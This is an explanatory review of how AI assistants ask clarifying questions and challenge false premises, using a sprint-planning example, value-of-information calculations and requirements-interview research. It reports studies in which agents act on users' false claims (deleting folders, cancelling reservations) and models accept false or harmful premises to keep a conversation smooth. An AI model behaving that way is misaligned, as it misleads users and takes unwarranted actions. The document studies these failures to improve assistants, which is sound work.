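# How turn structure and pacing affect what AI assistants elicit and challenge

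## Unstated assumptions and the ways a conversation can be organised

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini respond to requests typed in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a conversation. People's requests nearly always leave something out, sometimes because it seemed too obvious to mention and sometimes because they never thought to question it. The assistant can respond using the information it has or ask for what is missing.

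Turn structure means who speaks when, what each message does, and how many questions it contains. Pacing means how early questions come and how they are spread over the conversation. Both might affect what an assistant elicits and what it challenges. These are easy to confuse, but an assistant can elicit a great deal without challenging anything. Eliciting means getting the user to state something they haven't yet said. Challenging means telling the user that a premise is false or doubtful, or asking them to defend it.

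### One request and what it leaves unsaid

Suppose a manager asks an assistant for a plan to move a software team to weekly sprints "so that we ship faster". A sprint is a short fixed period in which a team commits to finishing a set of tasks. The team currently works in two-week sprints and finishes most items on time, but each release then waits about three weeks for legal and security approval. The manager knows about this wait but thinks of it as ordinary paperwork. Weekly sprints would not shorten the wait.

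Some of what the request omits is information that the assistant needs and the manager knows or could decide, such as how many people are on the team and when the change should start. Nobody is wrong about these details, and the manager can supply each one with a short answer.

The request depends on an unstated assumption that sprint length and shipping speed are linked. An unstated assumption can be true, false or undecided. This one might be true for plenty of teams, but it is false for this team, and nothing in the message shows that.

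A false presupposition is an untrue claim that a question or request treats as already settled. A clear example would have been the manager asking how to fix "the delay that our long sprints cause". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) describes a test that linguists use, which is that a presupposition usually survives when the speaker negates the sentence or turns it into a question. "We can't fix the delay that our long sprints cause" still takes for granted that long sprints cause a delay. The manager's original wording fails this test, because someone who says "we aren't moving to weekly sprints so that we ship faster" may well believe that sprint length has nothing to do with speed. A reader therefore has to infer the manager's belief that sprint length affects speed from the goal stated in the request.

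General knowledge is enough to reject a question about the present king of France, but not to work out where this team's releases get stuck. The assistant can call the assumption doubtful straight away, since releases can be late for many reasons. It has no grounds to call the assumption false until the manager mentions the approvals, so it needs to elicit that information before it can challenge the assumption firmly.

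Assistants also add their own assumptions. In *Asking but Missing*, Hu, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn questions about data into programs. "Which districts had the most withdrawals?" could mean the largest number of withdrawals or the largest sum withdrawn, and a model that doesn't ask has to pick one. Hu and colleagues call the chosen interpretation the model's implicit assumption. A sprint plan contains many such choices, most of them harmless.

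### Four ways to handle the request

The assistant could treat the message as a one-shot prompt, a single user message that it answers immediately with no further exchange. The manager would get a plan with a new calendar, a shorter planning meeting and a review every Friday. It might be an excellent plan for weekly sprints, but the approvals would never come up.

The assistant could write the same plan and state its assumptions, such as that long sprints are what holds releases back and that nothing delays work once it is finished. The manager could then object to them. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, permits this and several alternatives. As *SpecEval* (2025) quotes it, the assistant may ask a question, state or confirm assumptions, guess the most likely reading, or mention what information would improve the answer. The default is to attempt the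 task unless the consequences of a wrong guess would be too serious or the request is too unclear.

An assistant can only state the assumptions it has noticed. "This plan assumes a team of eight" fits the format but doesn't address the approvals. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tested deep research agents, which search many sources before writing a report, on requests with key details removed. Most often the agents answered with no sign of noticing the gap. When they did notice it, they usually stated an assumption and carried on without asking. In three of four conditions, the answers with stated assumptions lost more quality than the answers that showed no sign of noticing the gap. This doesn't show that stating assumptions does harm, because agents may notice mainly the large gaps.

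The assistant could instead batch its questions, asking in one message how many people are on the team, how long the sprints are now, and where finished work waits before release. The answer to the third would reveal the approvals, but only if the assistant thought to ask it.

The assistant could instead ask sequential questions, one per tur, so that each can depend on the last answer. It first asks where a typical item spends most of its time between start and release. The manager replies that it sits with legal and security for about three weeks. The assistant then asks what those departments check and whether they could check it earlier, a question that would have been hard to write in advance. By now the assistant knows enough to say that weekly sprints won't shorten the wait. But even after eliciting the crucial fact, it might thank the manager for the context and write the sprint plan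 without challenging anything.

Current models differ in how they handle missing information. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 86 everyday tasks, with a language model playing the user from prepared facts. Qwen and Google models often filled in missing information without asking or saying so, while the larger GPT and Claude models tended to state what they had assumed.

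### Why assumptions pass unnoticed

People routinely leave each other's assumptions unchallenged, and philosophers of language have a fairly good account of how. The account starts from common ground, which *Common ground* (Rubio-Fernandez and Harris, 2026) defines as the information that participants in a conversation treat as background for the purposes of their interaction. Information isn't common ground just because every participant has it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends Barney the same message separately. Both men know she is coming, but neither knows that the other does. Her visit would have been common ground if she had sent one message addressed to them both.

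In *Common Ground*, Stalnaker (2002) starts with a simple definition in which something is common ground when everyone believes it, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on. He then loosens this definition, because people can also treat something as shared when they only assume it for the moment, or even pretend to believe it. Common ground doesn't have to be true either, so the manager and the assistant can share a wrong theory of why releases are late.

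An assumption can enter a conversation without anyone stating it. Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, compared the background of a conversation to the score in baseball. If a batter walks to first base after three balls, when the rules require four, the batter has made a mistake, and the count doesn't change to make the walk correct. But if someone in a conversation says something that requires a presupposition not yet in place, "straightway that presupposition springs into existence", provided that nobody objects. Lewis called this accommodation. It lets a colleague say "I have to pick up my sister at the airport" without first mentioning that they have a sister.

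Accommodation saves a lot of time, but it also means that silence counts as acceptance. According to von Fintel (2006), in *What is Presupposition Accommodation, Again?*, listeners may let a new presupposition pass because they have no view of their own and trust the speaker to know, or because the point doesn't matter to them and they would rather keep the conversation smooth. An assistant hearing from the manager is in the first situation, since it knows nothing about the team and the manager presumably does. Von Fintel adds that listeners should go along only when the claim isn't controversial. The cause of a delay seems to deserve discussion, but the manager has phrased it as already settled.

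Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, looked for the same behaviour in language models, using questions about German politics. One question was whether voters resented the far-right AfD's opposition to permanent border controls within the EU, though the party actually favours them. A Llama model replied that there were signs many voters had been angry about the party's opposition. Lachenmaier and colleagues also point to a social motive. People avoid contradicting someone because it threatens that person's self-image, and models may mirror the habit. Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky (2026), in *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance*, likewise use accommodation to explain why models fail to challenge harmful beliefs.

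If the problem is that users leave assumptions unstated, getting them to state those assumptions might help, but the evidence is mixed. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents, meaning models that act through software tools, on requests such as deleting a folder that the search result showed to contain one item. When the user didn't mention the contents, 27 older agents went ahead in 67% of runs on average. When the user falsely said the folder was empty, they went ahead in only 28%, apparently because the claim gave them something to check. But when the user said "there is only one" matching flight reservation and the search had counted two, 18 older agents became more likely to cancel the visible one. Across tasks of that type, they went ahead 78% of the time with the false claim and 65% without it. The false claim about the folder concerned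 the record the agent was about to act on, while the one about the reservation concerned another record that the agent hadn't opened. The newest Claude and GPT models never acted on a false claim of emptiness, so the percentages describe a weakness of earlier systems.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a result that holds for any model, however capable. If an agent can't look up anything that differs between two situations, it must act equally often in both until it asks its first question. The manager's message reads the same whether approvals or long sprints cause the delay, so an assistant with nothing else to consult is equally likely to open with a sprint plan in either case. Under the standard Zhao and colleagues propose, an agent may act on a claim once it has seen that the claim holds, had the user settle it, or disclosed it while the action can be undone. The assistant may therefore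 still state its assumption and offer a plan. The plan is easy to undo, though six months of reorganised work would be harder to undo.

### What can vary between one format and another

An assistant that asks three questions in sequence differs in several ways from one that answers at once, and a study comparing the two can't show which difference caused the result. The most obvious difference is the number of questions per turn. Timing can also differ, because the same question can come in the first turn or the sixth. The order of topics can differ too. If the assistant spends its early turns on meeting calendars, the manager may already be attached to the sprint plan by the time approvals come up.

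The model can also answer before it asks a question, which gives the manager a draft to react to. Song and colleagues label each conversation by whether the model asked questions only before its first answer, only after it, both before and after, or never.

Conversations also differ in who starts the exchange. In staged elicitation, the assistant draws out information in planned phases before it answers, whereas in staged disclosure, the user gives information over several turns whether or not the assistant asks for it. Both can produce a transcript in which the approvals appear in turn three, but if the manager volunteered them, the assistant did not elicit them.

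The form of questions can affect answer times much more than the way they are delivered. *ProCompNav* (2026), which concerns systems that navigate to an object a user has described, had 20 people answer questions in different formats. Yes-or-no questions took a median of 2.69 seconds each and open-ended ones 9.25. The gap between batched and interleaved delivery was much smaller, 5.28 seconds against 6.27, though 14 of the 20 people preferred the batch. A study that batched yes-or-no questions and asked open-ended ones in sequence would therefore mostly measure the effect of form rather than delivery.

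### What a fair comparison holds constant

Above all, a comparison of conversation formats has to hold constant the total information supplied. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), models diagnosed patients either from a complete medical record in one message or by interviewing a simulated patient for up to 20 turns. Accuracy was 13 to 39 points lower in the interviews, but the interviews gathered only part of the record, and no model covered more than 37% of its fields. The drop therefore doesn't show that conversation itself makes models worse, because it combines the effect of the format with the effect of having less information.

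The gap between multi-turn and single-message performance can nearly disappear when both formats contain the same information. In guessing games, *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) gave models identical clues either turn by turn or in a single summary, and accuracy differed by less than one point on average. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) also controls for this by matching every multi-turn condition to a single message with the same requirements in force.

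Assistants ask questions to get more information, so an experiment that equalises what the assistant receives cannot show any benefit from eliciting. An experiment can instead fix what the user knows and is willing to reveal, then count how much each format brings out. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) do this with image requests in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. They start from a fully detailed description, remove some details, and have a simulated user answer only what the assistant asks. The score is the share of removed details that end up in the assistant's final description.

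The number of questions also needs to be held constant. If one group gets three questions in a batch and another gets eight in sequence, any difference in results could come from the number of questions. Even with three questions each, the sequential questions both arrive one at a time and can adapt to earlier answers. A third group that gets a fixed list one question at a time would separate these two effects.

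Planned stages usually come with a checklist, and the checklist may account for their benefit. Hu and colleagues compared a free-form instruction to ask about open decisions with one that listed five areas to inspect. The list raised the accuracy of the final programs by a further 9.7 to 18 points in three models. The models still asked all their questions in a single pass, so pacing did not cause the improvement.

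### What to measure

The most direct outcome to measure is how many assumptions surface. Hu and colleagues measure this as recall, the share of decisions affecting the result that a model's questions covered. On requests that four models still got wrong after their questions were answered, recall was 75% overall and about 53% for decisions the request gave no clue about. The approvals are that kind of decision. Surfacing an assumption and disputing it need separate scores, because otherwise an assistant that hears about the approvals but writes the sprint plan anyway will count as a success.

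False alarms, meaning challenges to true premises and questions about things that make no difference, count against a format. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) finds that weak checking of presuppositions makes ordinary question answering worse. Catching false alarms requires pairing each test case with one in which the premise is true, here a team whose long sprints really do hold up its releases. An assistant that raises approvals with both managers in the same accusing tone hasn't distinguished the false premise from the true one.

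Task success is whether the final plan would get releases out sooner, and asking more questions doesn't guarantee it. In *MedRoundsQA* the model with the best interview accuracy, 42%, had covered only 14% of the record. A question also achieves little if the user can't answer it. *Asking What Matters* (2026) makes this point about software tasks, where an assistant might ask an ordinary user for the internal state of a cache manager.

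User effort is usually measured by the number of questions and the time spent, but time is hard to interpret. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people who had answered clarifying questions, which settle what the user wants before the assistant proceeds, spent less time reviewing the responses, including those with errors. A manager who approves a sprint plan in half the time may have had less work to do, or may have stopped checking.

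## When a question is worth a turn

Every question costs the user some time, so an assistant needs a way to judge whether the answer is likely to repay it. Decision theory offers one. Raiffa and Schlaifer set it out in 1961 for people deciding whether to run an experiment before acting, and Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, adapted it to AI assistants. The value of information is the expected result of acting after the answer minus the expected result of acting now:

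VoI = Σᵢ P(i) · maxₐ E[U(a) | i] − maxₐ E[U(a)]

P(i) is the probability of getting answer i, and U(a) is how good the result of action a would be. E means an average over everything the assistant is unsure about, and max means the assistant takes the best action it can, given what it knows. The assistant should ask whichever question has the highest value after subtracting a penalty for asking, and act once no question's value exceeds its penalty.

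### Pricing one question

Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 0.7 probability that sprint planning is delaying the manager's releases, and a 0.3 probability that a later step, such as approvals, is. A plan that fits the real cause is worth 10 and a plan for the wrong cause is worth 2. If the assistant acts now, it will write the sprint plan, which is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 on average. If the manager could say for certain which cause is real, the assistant would always write the fitting plan and get 10, so a perfect answer is worth 10 − 7.6 = 2.4.

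Multiplying the 30% chance of being wrong by the 8 points a wrong plan loses gives the same number. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues call this expected regret in *Act or Clarify?* (2026). It is small when the assistant is nearly sure or when mistakes hardly matter. With a probability of 0.95 for planning, the answer is worth only 0.4. If a wrong plan were worth 9, perhaps because the manager could fix it in a minute, the answer would be worth 0.3 even at the original odds.

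A question helps only if at least one possible answer would change what the assistant does. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves that, leaving aside the burden of asking, information can't lower the expected result for an assistant that always picks the best action, because it can still take the action it would have taken without the information. The proof assumes that the assistant has the right probabilities for each answer.

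People seem to weigh questions in roughly this way. Tsvilodub and colleagues had 125 people choose replies to questions such as a customer's "What drinks do you have?" With eight drinks on offer, people asked what the customer wanted more often when they didn't know the customer's taste. With only four drinks, not knowing made no clear difference to how often they asked, but it made them more likely to list everything. In a second experiment, people rated how they would respond to instructions such as fetching a pot from "the cabinet". They were much keener to ask when there were two cabinets than when there was one, but no keener when there were three. Under the formula they should have been, since a blind guess is wrong half the time with two cabinets and two thirds of the time with three. As the formula predicts, people were somewhat keener to ask when a mistake would have worse consequences.

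The hard part for language models is estimating the numbers the rule needs. Dong and colleagues tested the rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flights and shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, and models using it kept asking questions for longer about a diagnosis worth 10 points than about an animal worth 1. But in the guessing games with the highest penalty per question, asking nothing would have worked better.

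A test with newer models is less encouraging. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) ran eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, on customer service tasks with simulated users. Their measure of the demand on users' attention was 29.5 out of 100 when the models could ask freely and 30.7 when an adapted version of the rule screened their questions. Capping questions at one, two or three lowered it to 13.7 on average, but task reward fell from 49.4 to 44.7. The adapted rule was based on how much the model would learn from an answer about the user's needs, which isn't quite the same as how much the answer would improve the result, so this doesn't refute the formula. But it suggests that a simple limit can save users more effort than relying on a model's own estimate of what its questions are worth.

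### One message or several

Suppose the assistant wants to ask where finished work waits and what the approvers check. The second question matters only if the answer to the first is "approvals", which happens 30% of the time. Each question takes the manager time q to read and answer, and each turn adds time t for waiting and coming back to the conversation.

The batch takes 2q + t. The sequence takes q + t for the first question and another q + t in 30% of cases, for an average of 1.3q + 1.3t. That average is lower than the batch when t is below about 2.3q, which is probably true for a manager sitting at the screen but probably not for one who checks the conversation twice a day between meetings.

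More generally, if the second question matters with probability r, asking in sequence is better when the burden of a turn, t, is below q(1 − r)/r, where q is the burden of a question. That means t must be less than q at r = 0.5, and less than q/9 at r = 0.9. Some questions, such as team size and starting date, are independent, meaning that the answer to one has no bearing on whether the other is worth asking. Here r = 1, so asking them separately adds a turn without saving a question.

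A batch of questions can also waste less if the second one is conditional, such as "If work waits for approval, what do the approvers check?" A manager whose releases don't wait for approval has to read that question but not answer it.

The comparison changes if users give up after several turns. Suppose q and t are both 0.2, so that the batch loses 0.6 and the sequence 0.52. If one manager in ten abandons the conversation when a second round of questions arrives, and so misses out on a plan worth 10, the sequence loses another 0.3 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.3 on average. The batch is now clearly better. If people are likely to leave, an assistant should ask its most valuable question first or provide a usable draft early. Asking early also helps because an answer usually loses value as work proceeds on a guess.

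All of this assumes that the assistant asks equally good questions in either format, but it may not. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models problems with facts removed and let them request the missing ones. In logic puzzles and problems about gene regulation, models often obtained more of what they needed when they spread the same total number of requests over several turns. But in school arithmetic problems, limiting models to one request per turn often made them stop too early and guess.

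The order of questions also matters when one answer determines what to ask next. In diagnosing pelvic pain, whether the pain is acute or chronic changes which examination should follow. Huang and colleagues found that models that asked questions in the wrong order reached fewer correct conclusions, even when they collected every necessary fact. A well-designed batch of questions can at least put them in a sensible order.

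### When to ask and when to infer

The 0.7 in the sprint example presumably comes from what the assistant has learned about teams in general. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) models when an assistant should rely on such general knowledge and when it should ask.

In their model, a user has n yes-or-no preferences. Each user belongs to one of two groups, one that starts with "no" on everything and one that starts with "yes", and each preference then flips with probability p. The assistant knows the sizes of the groups and the value of p, but not which group the user is in. It asks about k of the preferences, guesses the rest and gets B of them wrong. The user's utility is n − k − B, so each question lowers utility by one, as does each wrong guess.

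Suppose a person has ten preferences and belongs to one of two equally large groups, and each preference has a 10% chance of being flipped from the group's. An assistant that asks nothing gets half the preferences right and scores 5. If it asks one question, it can identify the group with 90% confidence and get each of the other nine preferences right 82% of the time, which scores 7.38. A second question lowers the score to 6.56 because it doesn't change the assistant's guesses. If the two answers agree, they support the guess it would already have made, and if they disagree, they give it no reason to switch. When preferences flip 40% of the time, even the first question isn't worth asking, because the group is such a weak guide to the person's preferences.

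Suppose that one group contains 90% of users and that preferences still flip 10% of the time. Asking nothing and guessing the majority's preferences scores 8.2 on average, and no number of questions beats that. But the assistant typically guesses nine out of ten preferences right for a member of the majority and only one for a member of the minority.

The manager is in the minority if most late releases come from bad planning. At odds of 95 to 5, a perfect answer is worth 0.4, so an assistant that subtracts 0.5 for asking a question should never ask. Not asking is the right choice on average, but one team in twenty will get the wrong plan.

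Park and colleagues therefore also consider objectives that give extra weight to the worst-served users. They tested the idea on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, counting each person's top two as liked and subtracting 0.3 from utility for each question. Four questions gave the highest average utility. As they put more weight on the worst-served users, the best number rose to nine and then to all ten. In the theoretical model, though, the best number can rise and then fall as that weight increases, because the questions also burden those users.

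An assistant can also infer what the user meant, answer, and let the user correct it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this on ambiguous factual questions with simulated users and a small Llama model. With the most generous allowance for long messages, their method asked 5.57 questions on average when its answer ended the conversation. When users could reply with a correction, it asked 2.58 questions and received 1.27 corrections, and its answers were about as good. This works because users know what they meant and can recognise a misreading. But the manager wouldn't correct the sprint plan, because it is what they asked for and rests on what they already believe.

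### Choosing among 655 questions

Park and colleagues' model is mostly about how many questions to ask. In *Adaptive Question Selection from a Large Question Bank for Field Recovery*, Gui, Zandi and colleagues (2026) fix the maximum number and compare ways of choosing which questions to ask. They study psychiatric intake, the interview in which a clinician collects a new patient's history. They assembled 655 clinician-written questions and allowed up to 20 per interview, one per turn, to establish ten yes-or-no facts about the patient.

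One method picked questions at random. Another followed a fixed order based on clinical guidelines, with safety questions early. A third, adaptive method had GPT-4o read the conversation so far at each turn and choose the next question from up to 40 drawn at random. A language model played four patients, each with five ways of answering. Every combination of method, patient and way of answering ran five times, for 300 interviews.

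Random questions established 51.7% of the facts, the fixed form 84.8% and the adaptive method 95.4%. Most of the improvement over random questions therefore came from having a sensible plan. With patients who answered readily, the fixed form reached 92 to 93%. The adaptive method's advantage over the form was much larger with guarded patients who gave short answers, where random questions established 26.5%, the form 59.5% and the adaptive method 89.0%. The form asked about each topic once and moved on even if the patient had deflected, whereas the adaptive method could return to it.

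The comparison somewhat favors the adaptive method, which received a list of the facts still missing at each turn. The form had nothing equivalent, and clinicians would use it for much more than these ten facts. Some of the 10.6-point overall gap may come from the list, so a fixed form built around the same ten facts would be a better test of adaptation. But the gap with guarded patients is large enough that I would be surprised if the list explained all of it.

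### Causes that are not on the list

The formula covers only the possibilities the assistant has thought of. If the assistant is considering long sprints and vague task descriptions but not approvals, the formula gives a question no credit for revealing the approvals. Dong and colleagues fixed the possible actions and questions in advance, and Gui and colleagues' adaptive method had a set list of ten facts to find, but an assistant talking to the manager has no such list.

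Models also tend to underestimate how much information they are missing. In Huang and colleagues' logic puzzles, models nearly always recognised that something was missing. But when a puzzle lacked two facts, they underestimated the number of missing facts more than four times as often as they overestimated it. A model that does this will stop asking too soon, even if it applies the formula perfectly.

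The best reply is that the list can grow. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method, a language model proposes possible meanings of the request again at every turn, using everything the user has said. If the manager happens to mention the legal department, approvals can be added to the list. But something still has to prompt the manager to mention it, and the method estimates the value of each question by simulating answers from the possibilities already on the list.

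An assistant could also set aside some probability for causes it hasn't thought of. Suppose about one request in ten has such a cause, and asking the manager to describe the last release step by step would reveal it. That question is worth up to 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, even though the assistant can't guess the cause. The one-in-ten estimate would have to come from earlier conversations.

### Answers that are wrong

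In Park and colleagues' model, whatever the user says about a preference is correct. That is reasonable when the question is whether someone likes sushi. But if the assistant asks a manager whether the sprints or something later in the process is delaying releases, the manager will probably say the sprints. If the assistant accepts that answer as correct, it will expect 10 from the sprint plan and get 2.

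Even occasional errors greatly reduce an answer's value. If the manager identifies the real cause 80% of the time, whichever it is, the answer is worth 0.8 instead of 2.4. At 70% it is worth nothing, because a reply of "approvals" would only make the two causes equally likely, giving the assistant no reason to change its plan.

The formula can allow for wrong answers. Dong and colleagues' method estimates how likely each reply is in each possible situation, and the likely reply need not be the true one. An assistant that allowed for wrong answers would ask the manager when the last five items were finished and when they were released, instead of asking for a diagnosis, since the manager may know the dates even if their theory of the delay is wrong. The dates would also give the assistant grounds to challenge that theory.

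The existing tests of unreliable users don't include any who sincerely believe something false about the world. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues simulated inattentive users who brushed off a fifth of the requests for clarification with replies such as "Just go with your best guess", and their method still did well. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) includes users who are uncertain, wander off topic or contradict themselves. But all these users have a definite meaning in mind and are just bad at conveying it. Ta and colleagues also deduct points when a reply is contradictory, though a contradiction in the manager's account might be the most useful thing a question could bring out.

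Another problem is that these studies mostly score the assistant on whether it delivers what the user had in mind, so it could score well by giving the manager the weekly sprint plan they want. *When and What to Ask* (2026) avoids this by testing eliciting and challenging separately. One set of problems has essential details removed. The other keeps every detail but adds confidently stated false claims, which the assistant must identify and correct before it answers. Because nothing is missing from the second set, an assistant can do well on it only by challenging the claims.

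The sprint conversation reaches a similar point once the manager has described the approvals. The assistant might now be 95% sure that they cause the delay, so another question about the cause is worth at most 0.4 and it should probably stop asking. The value of information doesn't cover how to raise the problem with a manager who still wants weekly sprints. The assistant could treat a challenge as another action with an expected result. If the manager would accept the correction half the time, challenging gains 0.95 × 0.5 × 8 = 3.8 over writing the sprint plan, less the annoyance to a manager who turns out to be right. But the 50% acceptance rate is a guess, and the real rate probably depends on how the assistant words the challenge and how early it raises it.

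## What requirements interviews show about drawing out unstated needs

Software teams have long had a professional version of the conversation with the manager, called requirements elicitation. An analyst finds out what a new system has to do, usually by interviewing the people who want it. Those people rarely mention everything that matters. *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi, 2016) defines tacit knowledge as knowledge that the customer has but doesn't pass to the analyst, for whatever reason.

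One of their customers, an art historian, wanted software to help identify who had painted a picture. He knew that many of the photo archives he cared about existed only on paper, but he didn't think this mattered to the project. It came out when the analyst asked whether the pictures were .jpg or .tiff files, and the customer corrected the assumption that the archives were digital. The approvals are tacit in the same way.

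An analyst can ask directly about things the customer knows, such as how an office does its work today. The paper archives were harder because the analyst didn't know there was anything to ask about. Sometimes the customer doesn't think of the need either. Another customer discussed the functions and safety of a smart elevator at length, but neither person thought to ask about certification.

### How analysts ask

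*LLMREI* (Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang, 2025) describes requirements interviews as normally having four stages. The analyst prepares questions and goals, conducts the interview, documents the answers, and then reconciles what different people said. The analyst can follow a fixed list of questions, which is consistent but inflexible, or let the conversation lead, which takes longer and can miss topics. Semi-structured interviews combine a list with room to follow up.

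For *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (2025), Shen, Singhal and Breaux recorded 14 interviews about how people find apartments, restaurants, hiking trails and clinics. One of the three researchers sorted the interviewers' 146 questions into seven types, shown here with examples from the sprint conversation.

| Type | What the interviewer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Topic change | Moves to an unrelated topic | How many people are on the team? |
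| Answer probing | Goes further into something the person just mentioned | What do legal and security check? |
| Question probing | Asks about part of the topic that the answer left out | What happens after the work is finished? |
| Confirmation | Repeats the answer to check it | So finished work waits three weeks? |
| Clarification | Settles a vague or ambiguous word | Does "ship" mean finished or released? |
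| Alternative-seeking | Asks what else there is | What else slows a release down? |
| Preference-seeking | Offers a preference to accept or reject | Would you want a review every Friday? |

None of these types involves disputing anything. Of the 146 questions, 71 made sense without anything the person had said before, so an interviewer could have asked them in an opening batch. Another 33 needed only one earlier turn, and all but two of the 146 needed four or fewer. Human interviewers seem to base their questions mostly on the last answer, perhaps because they are busy listening.

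Research on interviewer mistakes is more relevant to challenging what people say. Shen and colleagues collected 28 mistakes from 14 papers and studied half of them. Nine concern wording, such as using jargon, asking something too long or vague, or asking customers to design the solution. The other five are failures to follow up, in which the interviewer lets an unjustified assumption pass, ignores alternatives, accepts unclear words, accepts a contradiction, or never draws out the person's tacit knowledge.

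An experienced analyst then reviewed 30 of the recorded questions and judged that 19 let a tacit assumption pass, 21 failed to draw out tacit knowledge, and all 30 failed to look for alternatives. The last result suggests that that criterion is too strict for a single question. GPT-4o applied the same criteria and agreed with the analyst in 81% of judgements overall, but in only 67% of those about tacit assumptions. It is apparently hard to tell when an interviewer should have questioned an assumption, even with the transcript.

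### Helping people remember

Older research tried to improve the questions before the interview began. The simplest aid is a list of question words: who, what, when, where, how and why. In *An Empirical Investigation of User Requirements Elicitation*, Browne and Rogich (2001) used a theory of the elicitation task to build a new prompting technique and compared it with existing ones. Prompts in this research are either substantive (about the content of the system) or procedural (guiding how the person thinks about it).

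People asked what they need tend to report whatever comes to mind first, a problem that procedural prompts address and question words don't. In *Improving requirements elicitation*, Pitts and Browne (2007) devoted an experiment to procedural prompts, which remain part of interview training. Korn and colleagues similarly instructed their chatbot to ask customers to picture the first page of the application and describe, step by step, how they would use it. For the same reason, a step-by-step account of the last release could bring out the approvals, which the manager might never list as a cause of delay.

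### Misunderstandings as clues

Ferrari and colleagues noticed that an analyst's confusion can be useful. They held 34 interviews in which the same analyst talked to 18 customers about software they wanted. Eleven of the customers were experts in fields such as agronomy and health care, and seven were software engineers. The researchers picked out 232 fragments from notes and recordings that the analyst had found ambiguous.

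Sometimes the analyst couldn't interpret the customer's words, or saw two plausible meanings. Often the words were clear but conflicted with what the analyst had understood so far. One customer wanted an app that showed when the next bus would arrive and also where the bus was. The analyst couldn't see why anyone who knew the waiting time would need the position. The customer then explained the purpose, which the request had left out. The position would show whether traffic was causing the delay, in which case a passenger might choose another way to travel.

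By Ferrari and colleagues' count, 96% of the ambiguous fragments from the domain experts helped reveal something new, as did 91% of those from the software engineers. The experts' fragments mostly helped reveal knowledge about their field, while the engineers' mostly helped reveal requirements for the product. The researchers present these figures as information for the reader, not as validation of their theory. The people who developed the categories also judged the fragments, and the study doesn't show how much an ordinary question would have revealed at the same point.

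A misunderstanding helps only if someone notices it. A customer who wanted an automatic baby swing asked for "something that can change". The analyst assumed she meant the speed, but she meant the direction, which became clear only when she later described sequences of movements. Ferrari and Gnesi (2018), in *Interview review*, found that reviewing interviews afterwards revealed many ambiguities that had gone unnoticed. A language model could reread the whole conversation before every question, which a human interviewer can't do while listening.

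In one interview, the analyst also challenged the customer. A physician wanted software to suggest a diagnosis from a patient's symptoms, and the two had agreed that its goal was to reduce unnecessary visits to dermatologists. When the analyst asked for typical cases, the physician began to give some, then described doctors who prescribed an antihistamine when the patient needed an antibiotic. That is a problem of wrong diagnosis, which fewer visits to specialists wouldn't solve, and the analyst pointed out the inconsistency. After hesitating for ten seconds, the physician said that the main objective was really to help general practitioners recognise when a condition could be severe.

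The analyst challenged the physician by asking for concrete cases and comparing them with the stated goal, which didn't require knowing more medicine than the physician. The dates of recent releases could serve as the same kind of evidence with the manager. But this is a single case, and the physician had come to the interview to work out what to build. A manager who has already announced weekly sprints may be less willing to reconsider.

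### A test for models as interviewers

*ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents an environment for measuring how well language models conduct such interviews. It contains 101 requests for ten types of website, including online shops, dashboards and job search platforms. Three doctoral students wrote a complete specification for each site, then a short request, averaging about 22 words, that kept the main functions and left out the details. For example, a request might include searching for stocks and generating reports but leave out what the reports should contain.

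The omitted details are the implicit requirements. There are 632 of them, about six per site, and each concerns interaction, content or visual style. A language model plays the user and reveals a detail only when the interviewer asks about it. If the interviewer asks about something not on the list, the simulated user politely says it doesn't care. Another model, the evaluator, identifies which remaining detail, if any, each question targets. The interview ends when the interviewer stops or after 20 turns.

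Jin and colleagues checked the simulated user against 33 recorded interviews containing 555 interviewer turns. They replayed the interviewers' questions and compared when the simulated user and the original interviewee disclosed a requirement. Agreement was 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The simulated user's rate of premature disclosure was 8%, and its rate of missed disclosure was 13%.

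This check is weaker than it sounds because each question came to the simulated user labelled with whether it touched on a hidden requirement, so the agreement partly shows that the model followed the labels. The "real users" were also role-playing. The recordings comprise 15 interviews about a hair salon and 18 about a ski resort, the same numbers as in Korn and colleagues' study, where students answered a chatbot from a written brief, so they are probably the same interviews.

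The main score is coverage, the share of hidden requirements that the interviewer brings out:

Coverage = requirements elicited ÷ all hidden requirements

The other score, the turn-discounted key question rate or TKQR, rewards finding them early:

TKQR = [Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ hᵢ / log₂(i + 1)] ÷ [Σᵢ₌₁ᵐ 1 / log₂(i + 1)], where m = min(n, K)

Here n is the number of turns, K is the number of hidden requirements, and hᵢ is 1 if question i brings out a new one and 0 otherwise. A success on the first question counts 1, on the third 0.5 and on the seventh about 0.33. The lower sum is the best total possible in an interview of that length.

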